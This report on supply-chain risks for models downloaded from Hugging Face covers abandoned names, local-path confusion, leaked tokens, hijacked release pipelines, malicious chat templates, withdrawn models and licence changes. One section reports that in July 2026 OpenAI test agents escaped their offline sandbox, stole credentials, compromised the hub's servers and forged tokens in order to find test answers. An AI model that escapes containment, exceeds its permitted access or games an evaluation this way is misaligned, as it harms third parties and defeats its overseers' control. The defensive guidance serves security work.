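Microsoft's response is less clear. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* reports that both companies have acted on the issue. Saraf and Balassiano describe a fix only for Google, and they wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Azure customers should therefore check the original publisher themselves.

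The researchers also searched GitHub for code that loads models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked which accounts had disappeared. Thousands of repositories, including several well-known projects, referred to at least one name that a stranger could register. Some of the models no longer existed, while others still worked through a redirect. The study does not give separate totals for these two cases or show how many of the references programs use, so the number of systems at risk could be much smaller. But an attacker doesn't need a popular name and can pick one that a particular target uses, as SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* points out.

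Hugging Face models also reach users through Kaggle, Google's data science website, which offers thousands of them. Saraf and Balassiano found several there whose names an attacker could take over.

### When a local folder is read as a hub name

A program can also request a hub name by accident. Hugging Face's `from_pretrained` function accepts either a repository name or a local folder path, and both can be two words separated by a slash. If the folder is missing, the library looks for a repository with that name on the hub. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes how an attacker can exploit this by registering a common folder name as an account. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding security flaws in code, reported the problem to Hugging Face on 22 October 2025.

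Suppose a data scientist at the example company trains an adapter in-house and saves it in the folder `checkpoints/triage-v2`. The code works on the data scientist's laptop, where the folder exists. A new replica starts with an empty disk, so the library requests `checkpoints/triage-v2` from the hub. Normally the request fails, but if an attacker owns the account `checkpoints` and has published a model called `triage-v2`, the replica loads the attacker's model.

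The attack works only under these conditions:

- The local folder is missing or in a different place.
- The path has exactly two parts, does not start with `/` or `./`, and contains no character that Hugging Face forbids in account names, such as an underscore.
- The program has not set `local_files_only=True`.
- The attacker controls an account with the folder's name and has published a model with the matching name.

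If the program also allows remote code, the attacker can run commands on the machine. Otherwise, the attacker can still supply a manipulated model. The right names are easiest to guess when the code is public, because it contains both parts of the path.

A small change to the path is enough to prevent the mistake:

| What the code passes to `from_pretrained` | Where the library looks |
|---|---|
| `checkpoints/triage-v2` | In the local folder, then on the hub |
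| `./checkpoints/triage-v2` | Only in the local folder |
| `models/checkpoints/triage-v2` | Only in the local folder, because a hub name cannot have three parts |
| `checkpoints/triage-v2` with `local_files_only=True` | Only on the local disk |

An absolute path, which starts from the root of the disk, also works. Setting the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` blocks access to the hub for the whole program. This works for a service that loads everything from its own storage, but it would stop the example service from downloading its adapter. For large organisations, Hugging Face's security team recommends a paid subscription that can restrict downloads to a list of approved models.

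Checkmarx found a vulnerable path beginning with `checkpoints` in an official code sample from a Fortune 500 company, which fixed it within a day. Code from a Fortune 100 company contained another, beginning with `outputs`. The researchers registered `checkpoints` and several similar names to keep attackers from taking them, and Hugging Face briefly locked their account for violating its terms of service. For a team that finds an orphaned name in its own code, changing the code is quicker than registering the name and doesn't risk an account lock.

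Other people had already claimed some of the sensitive names, including `pretrained`, a folder name in the audio-generation project Amphion. Checkmarx found no malicious activity under these names and could not tell why their owners had registered them.

The team therefore returns to the file paths it set aside during its text search. Any path that the code passes to a loading function needs `./` in front.

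### How much the evidence supports

The companies behind these studies all sell protection against the problem they describe, so they benefit from alarming numbers and a new name for the attack. Legit Security ends its report with an advertisement for a product that detects AIJacking, and Unit 42 offers readers of its study a paid security assessment. But their central finding does not depend on trusting them. Two teams took over abandoned names two years apart, and other companies responded in ways that support their accounts. Hugging Face blocked a name, and Google introduced daily scans.

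The attack is also less new than its names suggest. Garrett Calpouzos, a security researcher at Sonatype, did not dispute that it works, but told Hackread that it was "essentially repo-jacking by another name", the attack already known from GitHub. Sonatype also sells supply chain security products, so it has a commercial interest too, but Legit Security itself had described AIJacking as a variant of repojacking in 2023. The 2025 study mainly added evidence that abandoned names had reached the catalogues of Google and Microsoft.

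No public report up to early December 2026 appears to document criminals using an abandoned Hugging Face name to deliver a malicious model. The known criminal campaigns used other methods. The fake Privacy Filter repository of May 2026, listed among the reports in The Hacker News' *Hugging Face*, used a lookalike name. The credential-stealing models of 24 November 2026 came from a new account, according to ThreatRoundup, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. In the Kokoro case of November 2026, described in Antipov's *Google, NVIDIA и Intel используют инструменты с Kokoro* (2026), researchers got into an existing account through a lapsed web domain, but the model is not known to have actually been replaced.

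One likely reason for the lack of known cases is that criminals have easier options. They can easily create a new account with a convincing model card and attract people who have never used the original. To profit from an abandoned name, they must find one that valuable systems still request. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, though, because a takeover after a transfer causes no outage and few teams check for it. The risk of any one name being taken this way is probably low at present, but checking is still worthwhile because it takes only minutes to check four repositories and three accounts.

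### What hubs do with abandoned names

Hugging Face has no clear public rule on what happens to a name that its owner gives up. The site's page on repository settings does not cover the names of deleted accounts. A user in the 2026 thread *How to change your username* searched the documentation and found no rule on how long an organisation's old name would keep working after a change.

Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names, according to a reply written on its behalf in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*. A publisher who stops uploading therefore keeps the name, and only deleting or renaming the account frees it. Users report that they can change their username only once, which limits how many names they release this way. Hugging Face told Legit Security in 2023 that it retires popular names, but it has not published how popular a name must be.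 In 2025, Saraf and Balassiano could still register names that two large cloud catalogues relied on. It is therefore safer for a team to assume that anyone can register a name freed by deletion or renaming.

GitHub publishes its rules in much more detail. According to its *Personal account reference*, the name of a deleted account becomes available after 90 days. When a user changes their username, anyone can claim the old one, according to *Username changes*. In both cases, GitHub permanently retires the combination of account name and repository name for any public repository that was cloned more than 100 times, or used more than 100 times in automated workflows, in the week before the change. It does the same for public repositories that contain an action listed on GitHub's marketplace. A stranger can then register the account name but cannot recreate the repository. According to GitHub's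 *Username reference*, a stranger who tries will see an error message saying that the repository "has been retired and cannot be reused".

| | Hugging Face | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Owner deletes the account | Others can register the name; no published waiting period | Others can register the name after 90 days |
| Owner changes the account's name | Researchers registered an old name in 2023; no published rule | Others can register the old name |
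| Popular repositories | Some names retired; no published threshold | Combination of account and repository name retired permanently |
| Inactive account | Keeps its name | Keeps its name |

Many models would easily reach GitHub's threshold. If Hugging Face retired every name with more than 100 downloads in a week, the example service's 1,008 weekly downloads of the adapter would alone be enough to protect `northlake/triage-lora` for all its users. The rule would not protect a model whose users keep it in a cache. An adapter that runs on 50 long-lived servers might get only a few downloads a month, so its name would become available for others to register while those servers still depended on it.

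### Permanent reservation and its costs

The most thorough solution would be for a hub never to give an account name to a second owner. This would close both routes for all models, obscure or famous, but it would also block people with good reasons to reuse a name. In the forum thread *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, users who had chosen the wrong kind of account asked Hugging Face to delete it, and staff did so and told one of them to start over. MaxwellMeyer had given a personal account the name of the user's company, which then could not create an organisation under that name until staff intervened. A strict rule would have locked these users out of their own names. It would also let someone permanently remove good names from use by registering and deleting one account after another.

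GitHub's narrower rule has similar side effects on a smaller scale. In *After the acount username changed, The repository [name] has been retired*, XuHandsome owned two accounts and moved a username from one to the other. GitHub then refused to let them create a repository under a combination of username and repository name that they had previously owned. In *Changing username case*, a user could not return to an earlier username without help from GitHub support, because one of their repositories had passed 100 clones in a week.

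A waiting period takes fewer resources, but it helps only after a deletion. GitHub holds a deleted repository's name for 90 days, so every system that downloads at least once a quarter has time to run into an error before a stranger can take the name. After a transfer, the redirect works throughout the 90 days, so users get no warning. Some software registries instead place an empty package, which Calpouzos calls a "security-holding" package, under an abandoned name, so that programs requesting the old name get a harmless placeholder.

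The best compromise for a model hub is probably to retire the combination of account and repository name for every public model, regardless of its popularity. A newcomer called Northlake could still use the account name `northlake`, but couldn't publish a model called `triage-lora` under it. Staff could make exceptions for owners who prove that the old repository was theirs. Retiring the combination would protect existing references, but a stranger could still register `northlake` and publish a `triage-lora-v2`, which people who remember the old publisher might trust. To prevent that, the hub would have to reserve the account name itself.

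## Judging the risk that a publisher's account is hijacked

A hijacked account keeps its name, age and followers, so it passes all the checks for abandoned names even when its files come from an attacker. If someone hijacks Northlake's account, the only change is a new commit on `main`. `northlake/triage-lora` still returns status code 200, the account `northlake` still exists, and commit `7c1e9ab` from the inventory is still in the repository's history.

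An attacker doesn't need to control the account for long. An upload in the evening can reach the example service's whole fleet before midnight. If the attacker then restores the original files, new replicas load the genuine adapter again, and the only evidence of the attack is in the repository's history and the service's download log. The team therefore has to judge in advance how easily an attacker could upload under each publisher's name.

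### Leaked access tokens

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, but only on the login page. A program that uploads with an access token skips that page, so anyone who finds a token with write access can publish a new version with a single command.

Tokens often leak because developers paste them into code that they then publish. In November 2023, a team at the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for text in the format of a Hugging Face token (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). GitHub showed only the first 100 results of each search, so the team ran a separate search for each pair of opening characters. It then sent every token it found to a Hugging Face function that reports the token's owner and rights.

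The search found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, including 77 with write permission for organisations' repositories. The researchers could have changed Meta's Llama 2 models, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, and they showed they had access by creating a repository called `test` in Meta's organisation, `meta-llama`. Many of the affected organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them.

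Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes a more recent search, in which Truffle Security found 787 working Hugging Face tokens in the hub's public datasets. Of these, 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights in an organisation. Lanyado's total was higher, but it came from a search of code, so the difference does not mean that publishers have become more careful.

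Few of these owners had published their token in a dataset themselves. Ayrey traced 63 tokens to datasets in their owners' own accounts and about 700 to text that someone else had collected, for instance from public code. Such collections get copied, and 44 percent of all the working secrets in the scan, including passwords and keys for other services, appeared in more than one dataset. Deleting the original file does not remove the copies, so the owner has to revoke the token.

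Hugging Face scans uploads to public repositories and emails the author when it finds a working secret. It revokes its own tokens automatically only for organisations with an Enterprise subscription. Everyone else has to act on the email, and Ayrey reports that many do not. A small publisher like Northlake may therefore leave a leaked token working for months.

Careful publishers can leak tokens too. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 public AI applications on Hugging Face Spaces and two similar platforms. The platforms advise developers to enter tokens on a settings page, and the application reads them from there when it runs. The researchers flagged 936 applications that followed this advice but may still have leaked a secret by writing it to a public log. They confirmed many of the leaks in a sample, though not all 936, and some of the secrets belonged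 to services other than the hub.

A token can also leak on the publisher's computer. Versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 of Hugging Face's `huggingface_hub` library often saved tokens in files that other users of the same machine could read, according to Aikido's *huggingface-hub is vulnerable to Information Disclosure* (2026). This exposure matters most on shared servers, such as those in a university laboratory that publishes models.

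The damage from a leak depends on the token's scope. A fine-grained token works only for the repositories and actions its owner selects. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) describes fine-grained tokens as the new default. If Northlake's token covers only `triage-lora`, a thief cannot use it on Northlake's other models. That limit would not protect the example service, which loads the `triage-lora` adapter, but a read-only token would.

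### Stolen passwords and malicious members

An attacker who has a publisher's password can log in and create new tokens, which may keep working after the publisher changes the password. Two-factor login stops most thieves who have only the password. Email is a weaker point, because if a publisher lets its web domain expire, whoever registers it next can receive mail sent to the old addresses, including password-reset links. The Kokoro case also began with a lapsed domain.

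Two-factor login does not stop a member of the organisation who turns against it, or a former employee whose access nobody removed, because both can log in with their own credentials. Reinstalling a computer does not revoke the access tokens stored on it, so an old token can still work after the computer is gone and the job it was made for has ended.

The risk grows with the number of people who have write access. Suppose that each person has a 1 percent chance per year of being hacked or turning malicious, independently of the others. With three such people, the chance of at least one case in a year is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. With 40 people it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. The 1 percent is an assumption, and a large company probably protects each account better than a hobbyist does. But users who see only a famous name on the repository may not realize that dozens of people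 could each change the model.

### Release pipelines and the Mini Shai-Hulud worm

Many publishers use an automated pipeline to build, test and upload each release. The pipeline has its own upload rights, so an attacker who controls it can publish without stealing anyone's password.

The group TeamPCP did this to ordinary software packages on 11 May 2026 with a worm, a program that spreads itself from one victim to the next. Walton (2026) explains in *Mini Shai Hulud* that the worm abused `pull_request_target`, a setting in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated workflows. The setting starts a workflow with the project's rights when an outsider proposes a change. If the workflow also runs code from the proposal, that code gets the same rights. The worm used them to extract the workflow's digital identity and obtain a valid publishing token.

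The malicious versions came from the pipelines that normally released the packages. They carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a package was built, so a valid signature did not show that the contents were safe. Once installed, the malware stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens. It also looked for npm tokens that bypass two-factor login so that it could infect the same maintainer's other packages. It added itself to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, and ran again whenever the developer opened either tool.

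Walton reports over 170 affected packages across npm and PyPI, including packages from Mistral AI, a French company that also publishes open models. Other totals for this attack can differ without contradicting Walton's. A count of one registry alone would be lower, and a count of malicious versions would be higher if the attackers released several versions of the same package.

The Mistral AI packages were software, and Walton does not report any changed model weights. But the same method would work just as well on a pipeline that uploads weights to a hub. Attackers could also reach such a pipeline through a leaked GitHub token. Ayrey's scan found 349 working tokens, 130 of which could be used to rewrite automated workflows. So a publisher that protects its Hugging Face account well can still lose control of its models through its GitHub account.

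### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

An attacker who breaks into the hub itself may be able to bypass every precaution a publisher takes. Researchers from the security company Wiz uploaded a model containing malicious code and used it to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Holmes reports in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that the researchers could view and edit customers' private models. In May 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets stored for Spaces and revoked some tokens.

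A much larger breach by AI models followed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model could attack computer systems with some of their safeguards reduced (OpenAI, 2026). The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they gained it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test and searched for them there.

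According to OpenAI's later technical report, on 10 July one agent, a copy of a model working on its own, found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access, and it shared the credentials with other agents. Anyone with these credentials could have changed the users' models without breaking into the hub.

Over the next three days, the agents uploaded a specially built dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal credentials, and eventually ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They also forged a token using the hub's signing material, which it uses to issue valid tokens, and downloaded a private file from a user's account, which the user could not have prevented by keeping their own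 token secret.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before Hugging Face or OpenAI knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. It reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger claim, "verified clean", about Hugging Face's container images and published packages, which include the Python libraries that users install. That claim does not cover the weights in the model repositories.

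The finding on models makes large-scale tampering unlikely, because replacing many popular models would have left many unexplained commits. It cannot rule out a single change made with a user's stolen token, which would look like the user's own upload. Hugging Face also did not recognise the attack immediately. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company had alerts, but nothing raised their priority or connected them during the attack. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions with AI's help.

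OpenAI's technical report gives some further reassurance. The agents wrote to public repositories on the hub, but the uploads it describes were datasets that exploited the servers, commands for the machines the agents controlled, and stolen data. The agents were trying to pass a test and had little reason to alter other people's models. They also changed one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories and opened a draft request to merge the change, but it never became part of a release.

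A team that used models from the hub in July can look for commits made to its components since 10 July, when the agents found the 14 credentials, and ask the publisher about any it can't explain. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, so a publisher who followed that advice should be able to answer.

The same agents showed that a company's internal storage can be hijacked too. They replaced the copy of a trusted container image in OpenAI's package store with their own version. Any system that requested the image by its usual name could then have received the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any system received it.

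None of these break-ins is a confirmed case of an attacker replacing the weights of a well-known model. Lanyado's team came closest with its harmless repository in `meta-llama`. That experiment and the July breach show that the access existed, but not how often criminals use it.

### When the publisher's own update is malicious

A repository can also turn harmful without being hijacked. Two of the malicious GGUF models that Düzgün reported in November 2026 for the security project Malspark came from an account called `Mir2k`. Both files contained the hidden Windows malware when the account uploaded them, but their chat templates were clean at that point, so nothing launched the malware.

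On 26 November the publisher replaced both templates, and the models then began every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If a user pasted the line into PowerShell, it extracted the malware from the model file and started it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that the publisher changed the templates twice that day. The first version looked for the model file in one fixed folder, and the second searched the user's entire profile.

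| Date | What happened at `Mir2k` | What a check on that day could find |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 November | The account uploads two models with hidden malware and clean templates | Extra data at the end of the files, but normal answers |
| 26 November | The account replaces both templates | New instructions in the templates |
| 27 November | Both models are still online, with 1,946 downloads in total | The same, plus Düzgün's published warning |
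| 29 November | Hugging Face has disabled the repositories | Nothing at the hub, but copies remain on users' computers |

The number of infected computers is unknown. Loading the model was not enough to start the malware, and copies from before 26 November contained the malware but not the instructions for starting it. Antivirus programs did not flag the files while the files were online, so a clean scan on 24 November would have given false reassurance.

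Removing the models from the hub left at least one copy available elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a malicious file from `timdedid`, the other account in Düzgün's scan, still available on 29 November on Ollama, another site for downloading models. The Ollama and hub copies had the same SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of a file's contents, and the Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

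Approval of a repository therefore applies only to the version somebody checked. In the support-ticket service, the component most like `Mir2k`'s models is the third-party fallback, `bitpress/base-8b-gguf`. The same attack would probably do limited damage there, mostly to the sorting of tickets, because no employee pastes the model's answers into PowerShell. A template written for this service could do more damage, for example by adding an instruction to mark every fraud complaint as low priority.

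### Rating a publisher

A rating cannot predict a particular attack, but it helps a team decide which components need the most attention. These are the main points to consider:

| Point | What lowers the risk | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | The organisation requires it for every member | No |
| People with write access | A few people, each of whom needs it | Partly: a public member list does not necessarily show each person's rights |
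| Token scope | Upload tokens work for single repositories and expire | No |
| Signed commits | The publisher signs with its own key, kept away from the upload pipeline | Yes, in the repository's history |
| Activity | Regular releases with explanations, from an account with a long history | Yes |
| Contact | A named person or company that answers security questions | Yes, by writing to them |

Outsiders can't see whether a publisher uses two-factor login and tokens with narrow permissions, the two strongest protections against the common attacks, so the team has to ask. A short email can cover whether every member uses two-factor login, how many people and programs can upload, and what each upload token can change. The team can't verify the answers, but a publisher who knows them has at least thought about the problem.

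Users can see whether a commit is signed, but they can easily misread what the signature shows. Git lets anyone who creates a commit enter any author name, so the name alone does not prove who made it. A signature made with the publisher's own key is better evidence, as long as someone who steals an upload token does not also get the key. If the hub itself signs commits made through its website, its signature shows only that the commit came through an account with write access, which a hijacker also has.

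Activity level can also be misleading about an account's risk. An attacker's commit is harder to notice among frequent updates than on an account that has been silent for two years. But nobody may be watching the silent account, and its old tokens may still work. Long, regular activity with a clear reason for each change is the best sign of low risk.

The rating should exclude downloads and likes. For models that third parties have converted, KIberblick recommends asking who is behind the account, how long it has been active and whether anyone can trace how the file was made. The account `Mir2k` would have failed these checks immediately because it was new and on 22 November had created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that other companies were expected to release.

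Three grades are enough for a small team. A publisher gets a low risk rating if the team knows who it is and gets satisfactory answers to all three questions. It gets a medium rating if it is identifiable and reachable but leaves some of them open. An unknown or unreachable publisher is high risk, and so is any account only a few weeks old. For the support-ticket service, the result looks like this:

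| Publisher | What the team found | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| `openbase` | Known company; requires two-factor login; 40 people can upload; did not answer the question about tokens | Medium |
| `northlake` | Known company; three people with two-factor login; one upload token, limited to `triage-lora`; unsigned commits | Low |
| `bitpress` | No name, no contact address, no reply to a message on the model's page | High |

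The small publisher has a lower risk rating than the famous one, mainly because it answered every question. That rating does not justify accepting new versions of the adapter without inspecting them, since an attacker would need only one stolen token to replace it. The fallback model is the first component to replace because `bitpress` has a high risk rating.

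## Preparing for withdrawn models and changed licences

A publisher with a low risk rating can still take its model offline or change its terms. Northlake answered all the team's security questions, but it has no contract with the company and no duty to keep `northlake/triage-lora` available. If the rightful owner withdraws a model, the service can fail even though the checks for free names and hijacked accounts pass.

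### What the service experiences when a model disappears

Northlake can delete the adapter's repository, make it private, or require users to request access, which Hugging Face calls gating. A gated repository's page and model card stay public, but only users the publisher has approved can download the files.

| Northlake's action | Replicas already running | New replica or build without a copy | What restores the service |
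|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the repository | Keep working | Fails | A copy from somewhere else |
| Makes it private | Keep working | Fails | A copy, or access from Northlake |
| Requires an access request | Keep working | Fails until the program sends an approved user's token | Approval and a token |

It is best for the failure to occur during a fresh build. If the company copies the adapter into its container image, the next build stops with an error, but replicas made from the previous image still start. The example service has no such image, so customers may notice the problem before the developers do.

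After a deletion, the team has three hours and 20 minutes before the last working replica shuts down. Each running replica still has the adapter in its disk cache, so the team should first stop the scheduler from replacing replicas, then copy the adapter from one of them. If the scheduler already waits for a healthy replacement before shutting down a replica, the fleet stays at 20, but it cannot grow at busy times and every crash makes it smaller.

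When a repository has been deleted, a browser shows a 404 error, but a program that sends no token often gets 401 ("unauthorized"), with a message that the repository was not found and a hint about private and gated models. An engineer who sees this may mistake it for an access problem and spend an hour replacing tokens.

Gating is the easiest of the three to repair, but Hugging Face grants access to individual users, not to organisations. If an employee requests access and puts a personal token into the service, the service will lose access again when that person leaves and the company closes the account. A separate account for the service avoids this.

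### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-known model withdrawn from Hugging Face is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway published in 2022 as `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`. It disappeared at the end of August 2024. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), users had downloaded it more than six million times in the previous month, making it the most popular image generator on the hub.

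According to the article, Hugging Face said that it had not removed the model, and Runway did not reply to questions. In the article's view, the removal resulted from its own inquiries about why the hub hosted a model whose training data included child sexual abuse images. That is plausible, but the article includes no explanation from Runway.

In the thread *Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face had responded to an earlier takedown request by flagging the repository for disputed intellectual property rights and saying that it might disable the repository later. A team that read the discussions on the model's page would have known about this risk, though few teams read those pages after choosing a model.

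Every program that requested the old name without a cached copy now failed. Some users misread the error. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* mistook the missing page for a problem with accepting the licence and asked for a reset. Models built to work with Stable Diffusion 1.5 also lost their base. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, a post on one such model's page, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned other users to switch to a different repository.

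The removal also broke programs for some users who had the weights on their own disks. Many people keep an image generator as a single weight file, which does not fully describe the model's architecture. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, fetched the missing settings from Runway's repository. Users who had cached that repository could still load their models, but others got an error until they named another repository with suitable settings, as the library's developers suggested for a stopgap.

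The support-ticket service has the same weakness. If the team copied `openbase/base-8b` but not `openbase/model-code`, new replicas would fail to load the copied model once OpenBase deleted the code repository. To find such gaps, the team can start a replica from its copies with all access to the hub blocked. If the replica starts and sorts a few test tickets, the copies include everything this part of the service needs.

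### How to recognise a faithful copy

Runway deleted the repository instead of moving it, so no redirect led to a new address, and users had to choose among copies that other people uploaded. Comfy Org, the organisation behind the image-generation program ComfyUI, published one as *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*. Its file list shows that a Hugging Face employee later added a version in the Diffusers format. A forum reply to aki0327 recommended another copy, from the account `stable-diffusion-v1-5`. flishh uploaded a third, which *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* labels as a mirror.

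A file's SHA-256 hash is better evidence that a copy is genuine than a familiar file name. Unlike the commit hash, it stays the same when someone uploads the file again. Comfy Org's archive contains two weight files, but its model card, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes only the first as hash-identical to Runway's. The second was converted to FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, and has an added metadata header.

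To check a copy of the first file, a user can compute its hash and compare it with one recorded before the removal. Anyone who downloaded the original from the hub probably has that record without knowing it, because the Hugging Face cache names large files by their SHA-256 hash. A colleague's old cache or an archived web page can also supply it. A hash published beside the copy is much weaker evidence, because anyone who uploads a false copy can publish its hash too.

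The converted file has a different hash from the original even if nobody tampered with the weights. Someone who holds the original can check the copy by rounding each number to 16 bits in the same way and comparing the results number by number, ignoring the header. If they all match, the copy is faithful. Without the original weights, a user has to trust whoever made the conversion.

Matching weights also don't show that the other files are unchanged. A copy of a language model could combine the genuine weights with a malicious chat template like the ones in `Mir2k`'s models. The team's inventory therefore needs a hash for every file, including the tokenizer, settings and code. If the team has no earlier hash to compare, it should treat the copy as a new model from a new publisher.

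### WizardLM-2 and the fake copy in OWASP's list

In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM 2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later. The team apologised on 16 April, saying in a statement quoted by Android Authority that it had "accidentally missed" required toxicity testing, which checks for abusive or otherwise harmful answers.

The deletion came too late to stop the model from spreading. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* says the hosting company launched the largest version just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI offered it under the name `mixtral-8x22b-finetuned` and labelled it experimental. A customer who saw only that name would have had trouble connecting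 it with the news about WizardLM.

WizardLM 2 was online for only hours, so few production systems can have depended on it, and its withdrawal probably caused much less disruption than Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5. But copies of WizardLM 2 were harder to verify. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for almost two years, and many people held the original files. Only people who downloaded WizardLM 2 in its first hours could have recorded a hash from Microsoft's own repository, and everyone else had to rely on those early downloaders.

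OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, describes an attack based on that situation in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*. The attacker exploits interest in the deleted model by publishing a fake under the same name, with malware and backdoors. OWASP marks several other scenarios on the page as real attacks but not this one, so the scenario is evidence of a plausible risk, not of an incident. The attacker would not need Microsoft's account, and people searching for a model that has lost its official page are likely to consider unfamiliar publishers.

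OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications in August. Supply chain risks ranked third in 2025 but are no longer in the top three, which are now prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (SC Media, *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). The ranking covers every kind of supply chain problem, so the drop does not mean that fake copies have become rarer.

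The reason for a withdrawal should affect what a team does next. WizardLM 2 was withdrawn because it had missed a test, which a user could run. If a publisher withdraws a model because of a defect, any saved copy still has the defect. If the cause is illegal training data, keeping a copy may create legal or ethical problems, and the IEEE Spectrum article says hubs should refuse to host such models again. The team should therefore ask the publisher why the model was withdrawn before restoring it for anything more than an emergency.

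### Withdrawals since 2025

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 models became unavailable in November 2025. Users on Hugging Face's forum, including one in the middle of a project, reported 404 errors for several of the repositories. They could not tell whether the company had deleted the models or made them private. They were advised to save the remaining unofficial copies, which totalled about 101 gigabytes.

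The loading problem from 2024 soon came back too. In the thread *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*, a user tried to load a file from a local folder, but Diffusers requested `config.json` from `stabilityai/stable-diffusion-2-1`, and the hub returned a 401 error. More than a year after Runway's removal, a program could still depend on a repository that its user had never named. A reply suggested passing the library the settings file that came with the weights and disabling downloads.

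Withdrawal is far more common among closed models, which companies run on their own servers. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3 percent used at least one that its provider had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, all the closed models used from these providers had been shut down.

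Users of a closed model cannot keep a copy, so a shutdown ends their access for good. Users of an open model can avoid this if they save the files in time and know which version they used. Recording the version is easy to neglect. Only 14 percent of the mentions of closed models that Dong and colleagues found gave an exact version.

### Where a licence is recorded

A licence change is harder to notice than a deletion because the service keeps working. On Hugging Face, the licence usually appears in the model card, a file called `README.md`. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the card's two parts, text for readers and an optional metadata header. The hub takes the licence label on the model's page from a line in that header, such as `license: apache-2.0`. Many repositories also have a `LICENSE` file with the full legal text.

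Both files are under version control, so each commit has its own licence information. The files can disagree, for example if a publisher changes the header but forgets the `LICENSE` file, or copies a card from another model along with its licence line. The team should then ask the publisher which licence applies and keep the answer.

A small edit to a model card can remove the licence label from the model's page if the repository's owner accepts it. In 2023, *Update README.md*, by l36jx, proposed deleting the line `license: openrail++` from the model card of Stable Diffusion 2.1, along with the marker above it that opens the header. The proposal also added an empty line but left the weights unchanged.

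Checks on the weights cannot detect this kind of edit, because the weight file's SHA-256 hash does not change. The repository's commit hash does change, but it changes with every edit, even a spelling correction. An ordinary `from_pretrained` call downloads only the files it needs to run the model, not the model card or the licence. A team can therefore have a working copy of a model in its cache and no record of the terms that came with it.

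Some licence terms are not in the repository. A publisher can set the licence field to `other` and link to a web page, and several model licences require users to follow a separate acceptable use policy on the company's website. The repository's history does not show changes to those pages, so the team also has to save dated copies of them.

Many users do not consider licence information critical when they choose a model. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 34.7 percent of users rated it as critical, compared with 48.8 percent of publishers. Users are probably even less likely to check a model's licence again later.

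### Whether new terms apply to old copies

A publisher that holds the necessary rights can offer its next version under any terms it likes. The licence on an earlier version mainly determines whether the publisher can also change the terms for people who already have that version.

Under Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, each contributor grants a copyright licence that is "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable". If Northlake released version 5 under these terms, it cannot withdraw the permission by editing the model card or deleting the repository. Recipients may also pass the files on, as long as they include the licence text and keep the required notices. The patent licence, however, ends for anyone who sues claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent.

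Other model licences give the publisher more power. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, Meta can end the agreement if a user breaches any of its conditions, including those in a separate use policy, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". Meta cannot use this clause to end the agreement simply because it prefers new terms.

The licence of Stable Diffusion 1.5, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, combines an irrevocable grant with limits on how people may use the model. It also calls for "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". A team that stays on an old version for security reasons may conflict with that clause. It is uncertain how a court would read it, so the team should record its reason for keeping the old version.

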